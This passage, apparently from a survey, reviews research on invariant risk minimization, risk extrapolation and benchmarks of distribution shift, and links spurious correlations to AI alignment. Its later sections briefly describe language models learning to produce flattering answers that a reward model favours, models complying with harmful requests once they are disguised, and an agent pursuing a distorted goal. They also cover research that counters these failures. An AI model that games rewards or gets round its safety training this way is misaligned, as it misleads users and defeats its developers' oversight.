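No method beat ERM's average by more than one point. Without oracle selection, IRM's average was a point lower than ERM's, but most of that gap came from DomainNet. On the other six datasets, the two methods differed by about 0.2 points on average.

### Oracle model selection

The Colored MNIST scores average over three test domains, which differ in how often the color agrees with the label.

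| Agreement of color and label in the test domain | ERM | IRM | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.7 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| 80% | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 65.2 |

ERM does well in the first two rows because its training domains include the one with reversed colors. In the first row, color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 10% in the other. Over the pooled data that is 45%, so color is nearly useless and the model learns the shape of the digit without any special objective.

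Only the last row tests the problem that IRM was meant to solve, and IRM failed completely there without oracle selection. It failed because of how Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings. They trained on 80% of the examples from each training domain and picked the settings with the highest accuracy on the other 20%. In those domains color predicts the label better than the digit does, so this procedure favors a model that uses color over one that ignores it. Oracle selection from the same 20 runs found an IRM model with 65.2% accuracy.

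They also tried choosing settings by cross-validation, holding out each training domain in turn as a practice test. This seems closer to the real task, but holding out one of two training domains leaves IRM only one to train on, so it has nothing to compare. In the last row, IRM still scored 10.0%. In the first two rows, cross-validation brought ERM down to about 46% and IRM to about 49%. In those rows, a model trained on only one of the two training domains learns a color rule that fails in the other, so cross-validation probably favored settings under which the model learned very little.

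Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stressed that oracle selection is not a fair way to compare methods for practical use. They limited it to one evaluation on the test domain per combination of settings, after training. They concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Every such rule assumes something about the new domain. Choosing by accuracy on the training domains assumes that the new domain resembles them, which is the assumption a user of IRM is trying to avoid.

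A hospital that can label some of its own scans is in a better position, as Kostin and others later showed in work on linear regression. But a developer who must deploy a model without such labels would have gotten 10% accuracy on this task with either method.

### Domains that leave the label relation unchanged

Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain changes the relation between image and label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that in the other six, the domain changes the images but probably carries no information about the correct labeling. For example, a sketch of a dog has the same label as a photograph of one.

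These are examples of covariate shift. *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the paper that introduced IRM, had already suggested that the method would gain little under this kind of shift, and Ahuja and colleagues confirmed this in theory a few months after DomainBed appeared. A supporter of IRM would therefore have expected roughly the near-ties seen on most of DomainBed, but not the loss of 5.5 points on DomainNet. That loss suggests that the penalty can do harm where there is nothing to gain.

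The one large effect is also hard to see in the average. With oracle selection, IRM beats ordinary training by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST, but this adds only 1.7 points to an average over seven datasets, and IRM's lower scores on the others cancel nearly all of that gain.

### The published version of DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2021 conference version covered 14 methods and 58,000 trained models. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), averaged 66.6% accuracy, and invariant risk minimization (IRM) averaged 65.4%. CORAL had the highest average, 67.5%, but no method's improvement over ERM was statistically significant. With oracle selection, IRM still beat ERM on Colored MNIST, 67.7% to 57.8%, but now trailed it on overall average, 66.9% to 68.7%. On DomainNet, IRM scored 28.0%, with large differences between repetitions.

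A new experiment tested why ERM had performed so well. Replacing a pretrained ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, which was about four times CORAL's lead over ERM and more than any of the 13 special methods gained. Augmentation added only 0.5 points on average, partly because the pretrained networks had already learned from augmented images, but it added almost five on the wildlife camera images.

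Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also explained why so many methods tie with ERM. Most have a setting, such as a penalty weight of zero, that turns them into ERM. If the selection procedure favors weak penalties, a tie may mean only that the procedure switched the method off. They added that nobody can rigorously prove a broad claim such as "algorithm X does not outperform ERM", since the results hold only for the settings tested.

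Both versions were available before the safety agenda of September 2021. The average results gave no reason to add an invariance penalty. The Colored MNIST results were somewhat promising, but nobody knew how to tune the method without labels from the new domain, which was a good reason not to rely on it yet.

### WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that their own datasets were the right ones, because anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect and label some. They suggested medical images from different hospitals or driving in different cities as more realistic tasks.

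A few months later, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets of this kind in *WILDS*, with help from specialists in each field. They required each shift to reflect a real use and cause a large drop in performance. They also required training data from several domains, with each example labeled by domain, so that methods like IRM could be applied. They left out several realistic shifts, including one between locations in driving scenes, because standard models lost little accuracy on them.

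They took care to separate the effect of a shift from the difficulty of the new data. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count regardless of how a model was trained. Where they had enough data, they compared the ordinary model with one also trained on examples from the test domains, and scored both on those domains.

The table covers nine of the ten datasets, since CORAL and IRM were hard to apply to the wheat task. Scores are in percent, except for the poverty maps, where they are correlations. The measures differ between rows, but higher is always better.

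| Task and shift | ERM, no shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumors in tissue slides, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Cell images, new laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Properties of molecules, new structures | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
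| Land use from satellites, later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Poverty maps, new countries | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Product reviews, new users | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion, new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

IRM beat ordinary training (ERM) only on the toxic comments. Koh and colleagues attributed that gain to their implementation of IRM and CORAL there, which showed the model more examples from small groups. Group DRO did better still, but its accuracy on the worst-performing group remained far below the ordinary model's average accuracy of 92.2%.

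How the settings were chosen can't fully explain these results. Koh and colleagues tuned every method on domains used for neither training nor testing. For the animal photos, these were a third group of cameras. Tuning this way avoids rewarding a model for shortcuts that work only in the training domains, and a real user with enough domains could do the same.

The number and size of the domains may partly explain these results. IRM needs many large domains, but splitting a fixed dataset into more domains leaves fewer examples in each. The tumor slides come from five hospitals, and only three supplied training data, which is probably too few by the count of Rosenfeld and others. Results on this dataset also varied by six to eight points between runs, so IRM's deficit there may be due to chance. The molecule dataset has many domains, but they are small. Its 437,929 examples belong to 120,084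 structural groups, fewer than four per group, and an estimate of the best classifier from so few examples is mostly noise.

IRM's drop from 29.9% to 8.2% on the cell images is still surprising. With a small enough penalty, IRM is almost the same as ERM, so tuning should have prevented such a loss. Presumably even the weakest penalty in the search was too strong for this task. If so, the result is poor evidence about causal invariance as a principle, but it does show what a developer who tried the method might experience.

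Koh and colleagues remained optimistic, noting that CORAL and group DRO had been designed for other problems and that WILDS offered more domains, and more information about them, than earlier benchmarks.

### Causal features chosen by hand

IRM may lose to ERM because causal features don't generalize better, or because IRM doesn't find them. Researchers can separate these explanations using tabular data about people, since each column has a meaning and an expert can pick out the causes. Nastl and Hardt did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

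For each task, they used published research to sort the features into groups. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. For diabetes, these were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider group of "arguably causal" features added those with a plausible or two-way influence. Obesity, for instance, raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. They called features that the outcome affects "anti-causal", such as high blood pressure, which diabetes makes more likely. They then trained a wide range of models on each group and tested them in a new domain, such as people of a different race or in another region of the United States.

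Models that used every feature had the best accuracy on all 16 tasks, in the training domains and in the new one, allowing for statistical error. They also tended to lose less accuracy when moved to the new domain. On seven tasks, models limited to causal features mostly just predicted the more common outcome. Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks that had such features.

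*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) used the same groups of features on some of the same tasks. Its averages for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, show the pattern.

| Features used | Accuracy, training domains (%) | Accuracy, new domains (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2 | 69.9 | 11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8 | 76.7 | 8.1 |
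| All | 85.2 | 77.0 | 8.2 |

Nastl and Hardt ran IRM and four other causal methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and none did better than an ordinary model trained on the features experts had chosen as arguably causal. They ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it identified a cause in only one.

They checked whether a few misclassified features could explain the result by removing or adding one feature at a time and by drawing 500 random subsets for each task. Almost no subset beat the full set. The exception was in predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, where models did better in new schools without the feature that recorded which skill the question tested. That feature is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so this exception doesn't support causal selection.

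But the causal groups were often very small, with 5 of 7,491 features for the tasks of predicting deaths in hospital and length of stay in intensive care. Causal theory guarantees stability only when a model has all the direct causes. A model with five of them can be inaccurate and unstable, like the one-cause predictor in the skin cancer example from Kostin and others. The wider groups are less open to this objection, but on some tasks they contain almost every feature (39 of 40 for sepsis), so comparing them with the full set reveals little.

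Nastl and Hardt argued that common tabular datasets are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions, and that supporters of causal methods now had to produce real datasets on which the methods succeed. They did not claim to have refuted the theory. Their explanation for the success of ordinary models was simple. If every domain contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the most accurate rule in one domain is the most accurate in all of them, and the best strategy is to approximate that rule with every available feature.

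### A reply from causality researchers

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, objected that many of the supposed causes were unstable. They examined plots in Nastl and Hardt's appendix for three tasks where causal features had done especially badly. Several features in the causal groups, such as race and place of birth in the income task, showed some of the largest changes in their relation to the outcome, while many non-causal features showed hardly any. They argued that either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured factors affected both the features and the outcome.

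They added a simulation in which the causal predictor can do better. The outcome is y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise, where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. A model that uses every feature does better if s is still 1 in the new domain, but a model that uses only x does better if s becomes −1.

The case with a single r shows how large the change must be. Suppose a and b are 1, and x, r and the noise are independent, each with a variance of 1. The full model predicts x + r and has a mean squared error of 1 + (s − 1)², while the causal model predicts x and has an error of 1 + s².

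| s in the new domain | Error, all features | Error, causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

Dropping the feature helps only once the unstable link has lost more than half its strength. But r enters the equation for y in the same way as x, so nothing there makes r non-causal. The simulation shows the danger of unstable features, whether or not they are causes.

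The reply persuasively explains why the causal models lost. If the features in the causal groups have unstable relations to the outcome and the other features have stable ones, a model that uses all the features should do better. But the reply doesn't establish that the labels were wrong. Only the relation between the outcome and all its causes together has to stay the same, so the outcome's relation to a single true cause can shift when another cause changes.

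The reply also does little to help someone who wants to use causal features. Machlanski and colleagues criticized the study for not testing whether features were stable before including them. Measuring a feature's stability between the training domains and the new one requires labels from the new one, which amounts to oracle selection. Invariant causal prediction already measures stability among the training domains, and it returned no features on five of six tasks. So the practical finding still holds that researchers who consulted the medical and social science literature could not pick out a set of features that generalized better than the full set.

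### Hidden causes

Reddy and colleagues developed the idea of unmeasured factors into a general explanation for ERM's success on such data. They consider a hidden factor U that affects both a feature X and the outcome Y, and whose average differs between environments. In one of their simulations, X is 0.3U plus noise and Y is X − 2U plus noise. U averages −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. Without the noise, X averages −0.6 in the first and 0.6 in the second, while Y averages 3.4 and −3.4. Raising X alone raises Y, but the environment with the higher X has the lower Y, so a model trained on pooled data can learn a negative relationship between X and Y. In a similar experiment, IRM and group DRO learned much the same wrong trend as ERM.

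No single rule based on X is right in both environments, so IRM has no invariant relation to find. A feature that carries information about U helps, even if it has no effect on Y. For example, a state's welfare policy may affect both household income and the chance of receiving food stamps. A column that reflects the policy would improve predictions in a new state, although an expert looking for causes might discard it. This would explain why extra non-causal features helped in Nastl and Hardt's study. The evidence that hidden factors drive the shifts in real datasets is weaker, because Reddy and colleagues inferred those factors from changes in the observed data and from a language model's suggestions.

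Reddy and colleagues presented the work at a conference in 2026, and their slides show IRM performing far worse than a plain neural network. After tuning, the plain network averaged 80.9% in new domains, group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. The gap looks like weaker evidence against invariance when the results are broken down by task.

| Task | Plain network, new domains (%) | IRM, new domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
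| Hospital readmission | 61.8 | 50.9 ± 1.7 |
| Food stamps | 82.0 | 78.0 ± 0.0 |
| Diabetes | 83.2 | 43.5 ± 31.9 |
| Income | 81.5 | 60.2 ± 0.0 |
| Unemployment | 96.0 | 94.8 ± 0.0 |

On three tasks, IRM's accuracy was identical in all five runs, which suggests that it predicted the same answer for everyone. On the diabetes task, some runs probably predicted the common answer for everyone and others the rare one. These results look like training failures. Excluding the diabetes task shrinks the average gap from 15.4 points to 9.3. Nastl and Hardt, who ran their own search for settings, found that IRM usually performed within the range of ordinary models trained on causal or arguably causal features.

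Other researchers had already found that IRM's results depend heavily on how it is trained. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared seven versions of the method on Colored MNIST. Most earlier work had computed each training step from all 50,000 images. With batches of 1,000, average accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.4%, and the differences between the versions almost disappeared.

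### Null results and missing shifts

A tie between IRM and ERM means different things depending on the shift. If the features relate to the label in the same way in every domain, a tie is expected whether or not IRM works, so the result can't distinguish the two possibilities. If a shortcut reverses in the new domain and the methods still tie, IRM has failed at the task it was designed for. Six of DomainBed's datasets are probably of the first kind. The seventh is of the second kind, and IRM failed or succeeded on it depending on who chose the settings.

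Even the uninformative ties have some value for a developer. WILDS and the tabular tasks came from real applications, and if shortcuts seldom reverse in such data, a method that protects against reversal will seldom be worth using. But these datasets are not a reliable basis for estimating how often shortcuts reverse. Koh and colleagues chose the WILDS datasets for their large drops in accuracy, which can have many causes, and the tabular benchmarks include whatever domains the data happened to record. A safety researcher may also care more about a rare reversal that causes great harm than about the average dataset.

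Even a dataset with the right shift can mislead if it has only one test environment. In the usual test for Colored MNIST, a model that ignored the digit and always predicted the opposite of the label its color indicated in training would score 90%. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended testing each model in many environments, with different strengths of the spurious correlation, and checking whether its accuracy stays the same.

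Ordinary training does much worse in a test built around the harmful shift. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines data from several sources, where the source predicts the label in training, much as the hospital predicted pneumonia in the study by Zech and others. In the test data, each source and each label is as common as before, and only the link between them changes. ERM's accuracy on the worst-off group stayed far below its in-distribution level throughout training, and in some cases fell as training went on. The model was not satisfactory at any point, even with oracle selection.

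## Safety researchers who argued for causal invariance

At least one researcher close to the 2016 agenda later developed a causal invariance method. Amodei and colleagues thanked David Krueger for detailed feedback on that agenda and Aaron Courville for helpful discussions. In 2020, Krueger led the work on risk extrapolation (REx), an alternative to invariant risk minimization (IRM), with Courville as a coauthor. Courville also supervised Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*.

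Krueger wrote in *David Krueger*, a profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, that worry about advanced AI was the reason for entering the field. The profile lists generalization, "especially invariant prediction", among Krueger's interests relevant to existential safety. Krueger also asks in it whether models trained on fixed datasets will understand the world properly or suffer from "spurious dependencies and causal confusion".

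### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, assumed that the differences between training environments show what kinds of change to expect, but that later changes may be larger. The minimax form of their method, MM-REx, minimizes

max Σₑ λₑ Rₑ(θ), where the weights λₑ sum to 1 and none is below λ_min.

Here Rₑ(θ) is the error of a model with parameters θ in environment e. If λ_min is 0, the maximum is the error in the worst training environment, and the method is the same as group DRO. If λ_min is negative, weights can be negative, which lets the method extrapolate beyond the training environments.

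The simplified Colored MNIST task shows the difference. One model uses only the color and the other only the digit. The last column is an imagined environment that continues the trend from 90% to 80%.

| Model | Error, color 90% reliable | Error, color 80% reliable | Error, color 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.185 | 0.325 | 0.465 |
| Digit | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

As before, ordinary training (ERM) selects the color model. Group DRO does too, since the color model's worst error is 0.325 and the digit model's is 0.375. With λ_min = −1, the weights can be −1 and 2, so the color model scores 2 × 0.325 − 0.185 = 0.465, its error in the imagined environment. MM-REx therefore selects the digit model.

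The variance form, V-REx, minimizes

Σₑ Rₑ(θ) + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ).

In the example, the variance is 0.0049 for the color model's errors and zero for the digit model's, so V-REx selects the digit model once β exceeds about 49. Krueger's team found this version simpler, more stable and more effective.

IRM requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment, whereas REx requires its errors to be equal across environments. REx can also help under covariate shift, by giving more weight in training to environments where the model does badly. Krueger and colleagues proved that equal errors identify the causes of the outcome in a linear model, given three distinct interventions on each input variable, or 300 interventions for 100 variables. The proof also assumes that the data include all the direct causes and that the outcome is equally predictable for every input.

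That last assumption often fails. Suppose the best possible pneumonia model is wrong on 5% of clear scans and 30% of faint ones. If faint scans make up 10% of cases at one hospital and 50% at another, its error rates are 7.5% and 17.5%. V-REx would penalize this model even though no model could do better. Krueger and colleagues acknowledged that REx cannot separate poor learning from unavoidable noise and may force a model to make "equally bad predictions everywhere". *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) later showed that V-REx can miss the invariant classifier when the frequency of the stable features changes.

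The experiments gave mixed results. On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy, compared with 66.9% for IRM and 22.3% for group DRO, but these results used settings that Arjovsky's team had chosen partly by test accuracy. Krueger's team then added covariate shift to the task and tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of shift. When the shift was strong, IRM never beat guessing, and V-REx did so in only 2.0% to 23.7% of trials, depending on the kind of shift.

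The average scores of V-REx and ERM differed by less than 0.1 points on the four DomainBed datasets the REx team had the resources to run. The most encouraging result was that REx did better than both IRM and ERM on two simulated robot tasks with misleading features added to the agent's observations, using settings the team had tuned on a third task.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found a weakness in theory as well. With too few environments, a predictor can rely on unstable features and still have the same error in each, so the variance penalty is zero however large its weight β is.

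The REx paper cites ImageNet-C, AugMix, outlier exposure and the softmax baseline for detection, so the people working on invariance knew Hendrycks's research program. But the 2021 safety agenda cites no invariance methods.

### The argument that more data will not fix causal confusion

By 2022, many safety researchers expected that scaling, the ordinary training of larger models on more data, could produce very capable AI. Some who favored work on causality objected that such models would have causal confusion, or mistaken beliefs about what causes what. Diverse data would not necessarily fix this, because an unobserved cause can change p(y|x).

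Their example was a model that predicts whether a person will buy ice cream based on whether the person is wearing shorts. The model has no data on the weather. People in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it is not.

In a city where the sun shines on 80% of the occasions when people wear shorts, the correct prediction is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25% = 77%. In a city where it shines on 20% of those occasions, the correct prediction is 38%. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both cities predicts 57.5% and is wrong in both. If the cloudy city supplies a tenth of the data, the model predicts 73% there. Even unlimited data from both cities would not help unless the mix of weather in the training set happened to match the mix where the model is used.

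Krueger and colleagues noted in a remark on one of their theorems that ERM will learn to use color if nearly all the data come from the usual Colored MNIST training environments, even if the rest comes from every other possible environment.

A city label would solve the prediction problem because the model could learn a separate rate for each city, so the example is a better argument for recording where data come from than for an invariance penalty. IRM would fail here for the same reason it failed in the earlier simulation with a hidden factor.

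The argument is stronger when a system acts on its predictions. Suppose a shop asks the model how to sell more ice cream. Shorts predict sales, so the model might suggest handing out free shorts. This wouldn't increase sales. People would also start wearing shorts on cloudy days, which would weaken the correlation the model relied on, so the system would have caused its own distribution shift. Krueger and colleagues wrote in 2020 that invariant prediction can sometimes use non-causal relationships, but that choosing interventions requires "a truly causal model".

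Predictions can also change the outcome directly. If a bank charges a borrower more because a model predicts default, the higher payments make default more likely. A language model has a similar problem when it makes an early mistake. It learned from text by people who usually knew what they were writing about, so it may treat its own mistake as information from a knowledgeable writer and build on it.

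The proponents thought causal confusion was more likely to keep AI systems from reasoning with human concepts than to keep them from becoming highly competent. If so, a system could skillfully pursue a distorted version of its goal, like the agent in the platform game that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin. This was their main reason for treating the problem as one of alignment as well as performance.

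### Objections and replies

One objection was that a large enough model might find the causal solution without special training. A causal account of the world is often the simplest explanation of a large body of data, and each spurious rule is one more thing for the model to store. Training text also contains a great deal about cause and effect, and people learn most of their science from books, not experiments. Researchers who worried about causal confusion found this plausible but speculative. They doubted that a model that could write correctly about causes would reliably use that knowledge in its own reasoning.

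As part of that exchange, critics cited the success of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on math word problems. The other side answered that doing well on a set of problems is different from doing mathematics robustly. Models' later progress in mathematics has made that answer much less persuasive, but mathematics does not test whether a model can predict the effects of its actions.

A sharper criticism was that neural networks can infer causes that nobody has labeled. If the data also recorded sunscreen sales, a network could infer that the day was sunny. The proponents replied that a network can estimate a hidden variable but cannot verify the estimate without environment labels or experiments. Prediction may not require verification, though. If the other inputs reveal the weather, p(y|x) is the same in both cities and the problem disappears. The argument for causal invariance therefore applies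 only where the inputs leave an important cause undetermined. One critic looked for such causes in real training data and came up with the website a text came from and the memory limits of the computer a program was written for. Failing to infer either seemed likely to make a model less useful, but not dangerous.

Safety researchers who favored causal invariance also doubted that training data would become so broad that a deployed model would rarely encounter inputs unlike those it was trained on. They argued that if people want AI to do tasks they can't do themselves, nobody can supply examples of those tasks.

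Proponents of causal invariance were least sure whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples or human ratings, would correct the spurious correlations a model had learned from its original data or only replace them with ones that hold in the new setting. Replacing them would be good enough for many prediction tasks, but not if the system's own actions changed its surroundings faster than developers could retrain it. A critic pointed to evidence that pretrained networks often already contain features that aren't spurious, so retraining only the last layer, which takes much less compute than training with a new objective, can be enough.

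Finally, failure under distribution shift might be a capabilities problem. Companies lose money when their products fail in new conditions, so mainstream researchers have a strong reason to fix such failures, and safety researchers could work on problems that nobody else will solve. The 2021 agenda similarly focused on problems that greater capabilities would not be expected to fix. Proponents of causal invariance answered that companies might pursue abilities that need no causal understanding, and that safety research on today's models might not carry over if the eventual solution changed models greatly.

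However, they conceded much when a critic argued that errors in new conditions were unlikely to be a major danger from superintelligent AI. They replied that a system at that level would almost by definition not be causally confused, and that their question was whether scaling alone could produce such a system. On that account, their argument is mainly about how AI will develop and only secondarily about how to make it safe.

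### What the dissent can explain

Safety researchers who argued for causal invariance thought that invariance methods might help, but that the required environment labels would be hard to obtain for the data used to train large models. They also thought it unclear whether the methods worked in practice, and doubted that the methods could fix causal confusion even in principle. Some of them had worked on such methods, so their doubt did not come from ignorance or hostility. Since even these researchers would not recommend the available tools with confidence, other safety researchers had little reason to adopt them.

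The list of objections is weaker evidence. It shows what advocates of causality expected their opponents to think, and a few critics who replied did hold such views. But the exchange took place in 2022, after the agendas had appeared, and was more about language models than the image classifiers used in most of the earlier work. The critics may also have thought of their reasons only when challenged.

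The line in the 2016 acknowledgments doesn't specify what advice Krueger gave or whether it concerned distribution shift. These accounts show that the idea was available within the field and that informed people had doubts about it, but not how many researchers shared a given doubt or whether it influenced the agendas.

A later advocate offered another explanation, that few people had made a convincing case for causality to safety researchers. The advocate listed a dozen possible uses, including guarantees about worst-case performance in new environments, definitions of harm, and ways to infer an AI system's beliefs. Most of these have little to do with training a classifier on stable features, so causal ideas could gain ground in AI safety without any revival of IRM or REx.

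### Invariance in later safety work

Liu and colleagues connected spurious correlations to inner alignment, a system's pursuit of the objective its developers trained it on. In their account, the intended objective is to predict the label from the input, and a model that predicts it from an unstable feature is pursuing a substitute. A driving agent that encountered traffic jams only in daylight, for example, might associate jams with brightness and be unprepared for one at night. They suggest that methods for removing spurious correlations could therefore improve inner alignment, and mention a "small but growing" body of work applying such ideas to language models and to agents that learn by trial and error. The connection depends partly on how inner alignment is defined, since a classifier that wrongly relies on brightness need not have a goal.

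Much of the practical work concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers by predicting what people will prefer. Developers train the language model to earn high scores. If the reward model has learned that people like long or flattering answers, the language model will learn to produce them. Krueger considered reward modeling one of the most promising approaches to alignment in the short term, but thought it would probably require good generalization.

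*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses augmentation to teach invariance. The training data include pairs of answers that differ only in ways that should not matter, and the reward model learns to score each pair as a tie. The model was more robust when trained with these pairs than when trained only on pairs that differed in quality. As with images, a person or a model must first decide which differences are irrelevant.

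Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid that step in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They split the language model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computed the reward from the causal part alone. A second predictor estimates the reward from the non-causal part, and training removes whatever information makes those estimates accurate. A penalty also limits how much information the causal part can hold.

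To test the method, they put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. If the additions were independent, picking answers by the phrase alone would be right on 80% of training pairs. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. A standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on familiar data compared with one trained without the phrase, while the new method lost 1.7.

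The result is impressive, but the causal label is hard to justify. The method doesn't compare environments, and its objective doesn't distinguish a cause of human preference from a feature that only predicts it. In fact, removing predictive information from the non-causal part should push the phrase into the causal part. The limit on information may explain some of the robustness, since an earlier method with a similar limit but no split between causal and non-causal parts lost 4.0 points.

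Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied V-REx directly to safety training in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*. They observed that a model may refuse a harmful request in plain wording but comply when the same request is disguised, so fine-tuning on human preferences has not removed the reliance on surface features. They treated different versions of a request as environments. Some were multiple-choice questions that a program could grade, and others were open-ended prompts graded by a less reliable AI judge.

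V-REx made the model much less consistent. Its penalty depends only on the gap between versions, so a model that errs on 10% of multiple-choice questions and 40% of open-ended prompts can reduce the penalty by getting worse at the multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced anchor invariance regularization (AIR), which penalizes

(R_open − R_anchor)²,

where R_anchor is the error on the gradable version. Training treats R_anchor as a fixed number in this term, so the penalty acts only on the open-ended answers. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter model handled every version of a task correctly. The new tasks came from different generating models and prompt-writing procedures.

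| Training | Safety, familiar tasks (%) | Safety, new tasks (%) | Math, familiar tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invariance penalty | 71.2 | 13.7 | 64.6 |
| With V-REx | 35.4 | 8.8 | 60.7 |
| With AIR | 84.6 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

V-REx did less damage in math, where a program could check most of the answers. As with IRM, its losses depend on how strongly the team applied the penalty. AIR's gain on new safety tasks is large. The team didn't have to search for naturally occurring environments, because it wrote the different versions itself and knew which ones shared an intent. That solves the problem of missing environment labels, but it means people again decided in advance which differences the model should ignore.

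## Audits: did the benchmarks test reliance on spurious correlations?

On any benchmark where a shortcut still works, a model that uses the shortcut will beat one that ignores it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argued that this is why ordinary training (ERM) so often wins comparisons like DomainBed. The paper calls a benchmark misspecified if researchers use it to measure robustness to spurious correlations, but those correlations don't change in the test data in a way that would hurt a model relying on them.

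### When a benchmark can expose a shortcut

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, gives a condition in words for a benchmark to test reliance on spurious correlations. The non-causal correlations that help in training must reverse in the test data, or their signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. The 2025 paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears, meaning that models that do better on familiar data no longer reliably do better under shift.

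A medical case shows why the shift has to be large enough. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognize collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after the diagnosis. Suppose such a model computes two scores for each X-ray. The lung score is Y plus noise, where Y is +1 for a collapsed lung and −1 for a healthy one. The tube score is sY plus noise, where s is the strength of the link between tubes and collapsed lungs. The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, and s is 1 at the training hospital. The model predicts a collapsed lung if the lung score plus w times the tube score is positive. Its accuracy is then

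Φ((1 + ws)/√(1 + w²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Weight on the tube (w) | Accuracy at training hospital, s = 1 (%) | New hospital, s = 0.9 (%) | New hospital, s = 0 (%) | New hospital, s = −1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 81.4 | 67.3 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 91.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |

At the new hospital where s is 0.9, models that rely more on the tube do better, just as they do at the training hospital. A developer who tested only there would see accuracy on the line and might conclude that the shortcut was harmless. At the other two new hospitals, the ranking reverses. The model with equal weights falls behind the lung-only model only once s drops below about 0.41, so a slightly weaker link is not enough to expose the problem. Extra noise in the tube score can also expose it, but if s stays at 1, the variance of that noise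 has to more than triple.

Salaudeen and Chiou's team audited leading datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show accuracy on the line. By their theory, this suggests that the datasets are misspecified. A second audit, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found strong correlations between in-distribution and OOD accuracy across models: 0.81 on the PACS images, 0.86 on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and 0.89 on the wildlife photographs in Terra Incognita. Colored MNIST, by contrast, meets the theory's condition by design when the color agrees with the label in only 10% of test images.

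The first audit found only a few well-specified datasets. It recommended looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations without anyone having to construct the shift. Stanford HAI also advises against averaging results across datasets, because averages can hide important differences, as DomainBed's did.

A straight line can also appear when all the tested models share a shortcut, as in the earlier example of misleading backgrounds, so it does not prove that a benchmark is misspecified.

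An earlier audit, *OoD Bench* (2022), measured two kinds of distribution shift in existing datasets and grouped benchmarks by which kind dominated. Methods that did well on one group showed limitations on the other.

### Failures hidden in the average

Even a test set with a strong positive correlation can contain many images on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a procedure called OODSelect to find these images. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models with different architectures, pretraining and settings, and recorded which test images each model classified correctly.

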